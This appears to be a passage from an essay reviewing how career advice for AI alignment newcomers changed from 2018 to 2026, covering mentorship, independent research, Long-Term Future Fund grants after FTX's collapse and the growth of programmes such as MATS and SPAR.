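In the spring of 2023, Ngo, then at OpenAI, published the career advice he gave most often. He wrote in *AGI safety career advice* (Ngo, 2023) that "Alignment is mentorship-constrained", meaning that the field had too few people able to train newcomers. He therefore advised anyone with little research experience to make finding the best possible mentor their main priority, for example in a professor's lab or through an internship at an AI company.

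By itself, this advice can't relieve the shortage. If 100 newcomers compete for 30 mentored places, only 30 will get one, even if all 100 follow Ngo's advice. The advice helps the field only if people find mentors who would otherwise have trained nobody in alignment. Ngo suggested that a newcomer's best mentor might be outside the field, because most of the best researchers and mentors weren't working on alignment yet.

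By 2023, Ngo wanted a junior's mentor to be excited about supervising something relevant to alignment, because PhDs are long and he thought AI might advance quickly. Critch and Rogers-Smith had not set this condition. Advice from 2018 and 2022 had told juniors that any good training would do for a while.

Ngo said people occasionally start doing great work without a mentor, and advised anyone excited by the idea to try it on research where they would quickly find out if they were wrong. He thought mechanistic interpretability was much easier to do outside companies than research on how people can supervise more capable models.

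Ngo's view of conceptual work was much less encouraging. He told juniors to assume it was useless until it led to code or a theorem, and to expect to produce the code or theorem themselves. The main exception was threat modelling, or working out how AI might cause a catastrophe. He also listed Wentworth's work on natural abstractions among the research he thought many newcomers overrated. He and Wentworth therefore disagreed about which problems were worth a newcomer's time as well as about how to learn. Someone who shares Wentworth's view of the problems has less reason to accept Ngo's advice about mentors in full.

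Ngo was much more relaxed about people figuring out a subject on their own in AI governance. He listed about two dozen topics, such as how inspectors might detect data centres, and said that none had a world expert on its relevance to advanced AI. He thought it very plausible that someone with no background could advance knowledge of one of them within six months. He seems to reason that a newcomer can quickly become the best-informed person on a narrow question nobody has studied. In technical alignment, however, beginners first have to learn how to do research.

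### The funding shortage after FTX

The cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed in November 2022. Its founders had been among the largest donors to work on AI risk, and grantmakers suddenly had less money for a growing number of applicants. Bergal and colleagues report that the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) received an average of 35 applications a month in the second half of 2021, 69 in 2022 and 90 in the first part of 2023.

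The fund raised its bar at the end of 2022. By its managers' own ratings, 28% of the grants it had made earlier that year would have failed the new standard. In mid-2023, it put the bottom 40% or so of the grants above the bar on hold. Under both changes, it would have paid about 43% of those earlier grants without delay. In July 2023 it had $992,871 in reserve, about a month's spending.

These figures cover all of the fund's grants, so they don't show whether solo researchers did worse than anyone else. Solo researchers were probably more vulnerable, though, because an organisation with several donors can delay a hire, while someone living on a single grant may have to find a job within weeks.

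Independent researchers could still get funding. In 2023 the fund approved $220,000 for Alexander Turner to do a year of alignment research, though it hadn't yet paid him when it published its report. He had received several smaller grants since 2019, including a supplement to a fellowship at a Berkeley research centre. Oliver Habryka, the fund manager who evaluated the grant, was not excited about most of Turner's research directions. He still thought the grants to Turner were probably among the fund's best in recent years, because the work was good and had shown Habryka to be at least partly wrong about those directions.

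Turner's stipend also shows how expensive independent research had become. Habryka's rule of thumb was to pay researchers 30% less than industry would. He thought self-employed people should get 20–40% more than that, since they pay for their own insurance and administration. For someone who could earn $200,000 in industry, that comes to between $168,000 and $196,000. After FTX collapsed, he was reconsidering the rule and wondered whether the fund should accept losing some talented people to pay for more projects.

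Researchers argued about what this meant for juniors. In a forum discussion a couple of months after the collapse, someone at FAR.AI described independent research as the default for people who couldn't get a full-time job. The commenter doubted that most of them would become good senior researchers without working alongside experienced people, and thought that an unsuccessful solo period looked bad on a CV, whereas even a mediocre PhD came with a title.

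One person who replied argued for continuing to fund individuals. They said that money for independent alignment research was still easier to get than money for most other independent research, and that without it people might join frontier companies even when that wasn't their best option. They also guessed that the best junior researchers would be ready to lead teams after a year or two of research on their own. An independent researcher in London said that several months of solo work had built some useful skills, but that ideas developed slowly and it was hard to know when to try something else without more experienced people to ask.

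### Advice in 2025 and 2026

Nanda's recent advice is more favourable to working alone than "find a mentor" suggests. In 2025 he told beginners that interpretability is unusually easy to learn alone because it has good teaching materials, needs little computing power and gives quick feedback. He wrote most of his guidance for readers without a mentor. He also said that people will care about a good paper whether its author is in a prestigious PhD programme or works independently. But he thinks a good mentor greatly speeds up progress, and when he began supervising he was surprised how much difference a weekly meeting could make.

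In his interview with 80,000 Hours, he said that newcomers now have better teaching materials, programmes such as MATS and many more job openings than when he started. He also thinks language models have made it easier to enter a field, because they can do many things at a junior level. After university, he took a gap year and did three internships at different safety labs. He didn't enjoy any of them very much, but they convinced him that the problem was real and he could do useful work on it. He then became roughly the fourth member of Anthropic's interpretability team. He is glad he skipped a PhD, but he entered the field by working in four teams in a row.

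Nanda mentors mostly through MATS, so he sees how the juniors he selects do but knows much less about those he turns down. He also recruits from the audience he advises. Neither fact makes his advice wrong, but he can judge what a weekly meeting adds better than he can judge what happens to people who never get one.

80,000 Hours has long presented a job in an organisation as the goal. In an older *AI safety researcher career review*, it told readers to aim for a position at a top safety research centre in industry, a nonprofit or a university, and eventually to lead research there. In a separate review, it described leading AI companies as among the best places to gain AI-specific skills and credentials, but warned that some roles could do substantial harm.

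The firmest recent advice against starting alone comes from a BlueDot course facilitator, who in 2026 advised people to write their first paper in a part-time team programme such as SPAR. The facilitator is well placed to know what people plan to do, having met many engineers and scientists who want to change fields, including some who decided to write a paper alone after MATS rejected them. But the facilitator gives no figures on how the solo papers turned out.

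This advice goes further than Hobbhahn's. People who disliked one fellowship should apply to another, or try a different mentor, before they consider working alone. People who have been accepted but feel unready should go anyway and let the organisers worry about whether accepting them was a mistake. The second recommendation seems sound, since the organisers have seen many more applicants than the person doubting themselves has. The first is harder to judge, because some people who dislike a fellowship had the wrong mentor and others work better alone.

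Recent advice to mathematicians is different. *Math for AI safety* (September 2026) invites them to pick an open problem in a familiar mathematical language, reduce it to the simplest interesting case and start proving things. It mentions that MATS and SPAR can provide a mentor for a first project, but does not require one to start.

The invitation resembles the exception Ngo made for research with fast feedback. It directs readers to a collection of proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of an argument, and of verdicts on submitted solutions to some of the open problems. A mathematician working alone can therefore find out without a supervisor that a proof is wrong. The check can't establish whether the theorem matters for safety, though whoever selected the problem has already made part of that judgement.

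These advisers bring up timelines mostly to question long degrees, and none argues that AI is coming so soon that beginners should skip having a mentor. Rogers-Smith made much the same point about PhDs in 2022 as Gleave and colleagues did two years later. Nanda refuses to give a forecast in public. He thinks the safety community should put much of its effort into work that would help if advanced AI came very soon, and some into projects that take more than five years to produce results. A three-month programme is compatible with almost any forecast, which may be one reason advisers like it.

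### Did anyone change their mind?

To find out whether advisers reversed themselves, we have to compare what the same people said or did at different times.

| Adviser | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Adam Gleave | 2020: great work is hard to do alone, but grants are useful as a bridge to a job | 2024: most people need at least an hour with a mentor every other week |
| Asya Bergal | 2020: excited about funding independent work, partly because jobs are scarce | 2023: the fund did well overall |
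| Neel Nanda | 2022: helped to start *How to pursue a career in technical AI alignment* | 2025: beginners can learn interpretability alone but should try hard to find a mentor |
| John Wentworth | 2021: the field needs more independent researchers | By late 2022: had supervised many MATS fellows; still works on his own agenda |
| Marius Hobbhahn | 2022: a suitable programme is almost surely better than working alone | Went on to lead an organisation that employs researchers |

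None of the five clearly reversed their position. Gleave's answers are the best test of this because he addressed nearly the same question several times, and he was already cautious in 2020. Wentworth now helps train people in a programme, but supervising beginners doesn't contradict his belief that the field needs researchers with their own agendas. Bergal's later statement was about the fund's grants in general, so we can infer little from it about her view of independence.

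Five people are a small sample, and someone who has lost faith in independent research may never write a post about it. Still, the advice seems to have changed mostly because different people are giving it. MATS, SPAR and BlueDot have created many mentors, organisers and course facilitators, who meet newcomers every week and have reasons to write guidance for them. Independent researchers usually have no applicants to advise. As programmes grow, newcomers will hear more often from people who believe in programmes, even if nobody changes their opinion.

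### Three explanations for the shift

The best-supported change is the growth in supervised places. MATS had about 157 alumni from its first four programmes, which ran twice a year, so it trained roughly 80 people a year. Three fellowships a year with about 120 fellows each would train about 360. In 2022, Rogers-Smith told readers that MATS applications were closed but that future cohorts were likely. In 2026, an adviser can name several programmes and tell people to apply to another if the first rejects them. Nanda mentions the better infrastructure when he encourages people to start now.

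The increase in programme places can explain why advisers recommend programmes so readily, but advisers already thought supervision was better before that increase. Gleave held that view in 2020, before MATS had run its first cohort.

The timing is also a problem for the view that a lack of money changed the advice. Bergal and colleagues give exact figures for the shortage after FTX collapsed, but Rogers-Smith had ranked independent work below a mentor and a good PhD several months earlier. The shortage probably made a solo career a worse plan without changing many people's opinion of solo research. Scarcity also describes 2026 poorly, since BlueDot now gives small grants within days. The purpose of funding has changed more than its availability, and most of it now goes to career changes and new organisations.

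The third explanation is that advisers saw independent researchers do badly. Several advisers clearly had cases in mind, including the manager who called solo work a trap for certain people, and Hobbhahn's account of a typical solo grant sounds like something he had seen happen. But none of them gives figures, and the available evidence is mixed. Sempere found that most early grantees who pursued a research direction had visibly done well, and Habryka counted repeated grants to one researcher among the fund's best.

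The LTFF's files could help settle this. Since renewals depended on strong progress, each decision on a second application recorded a manager's view of the first grant. As the fund closes, its managers could publish how many solo researchers reapplied, how many they turned down, and how often the reason was weak work, a lack of money or a better option elsewhere for the researcher.
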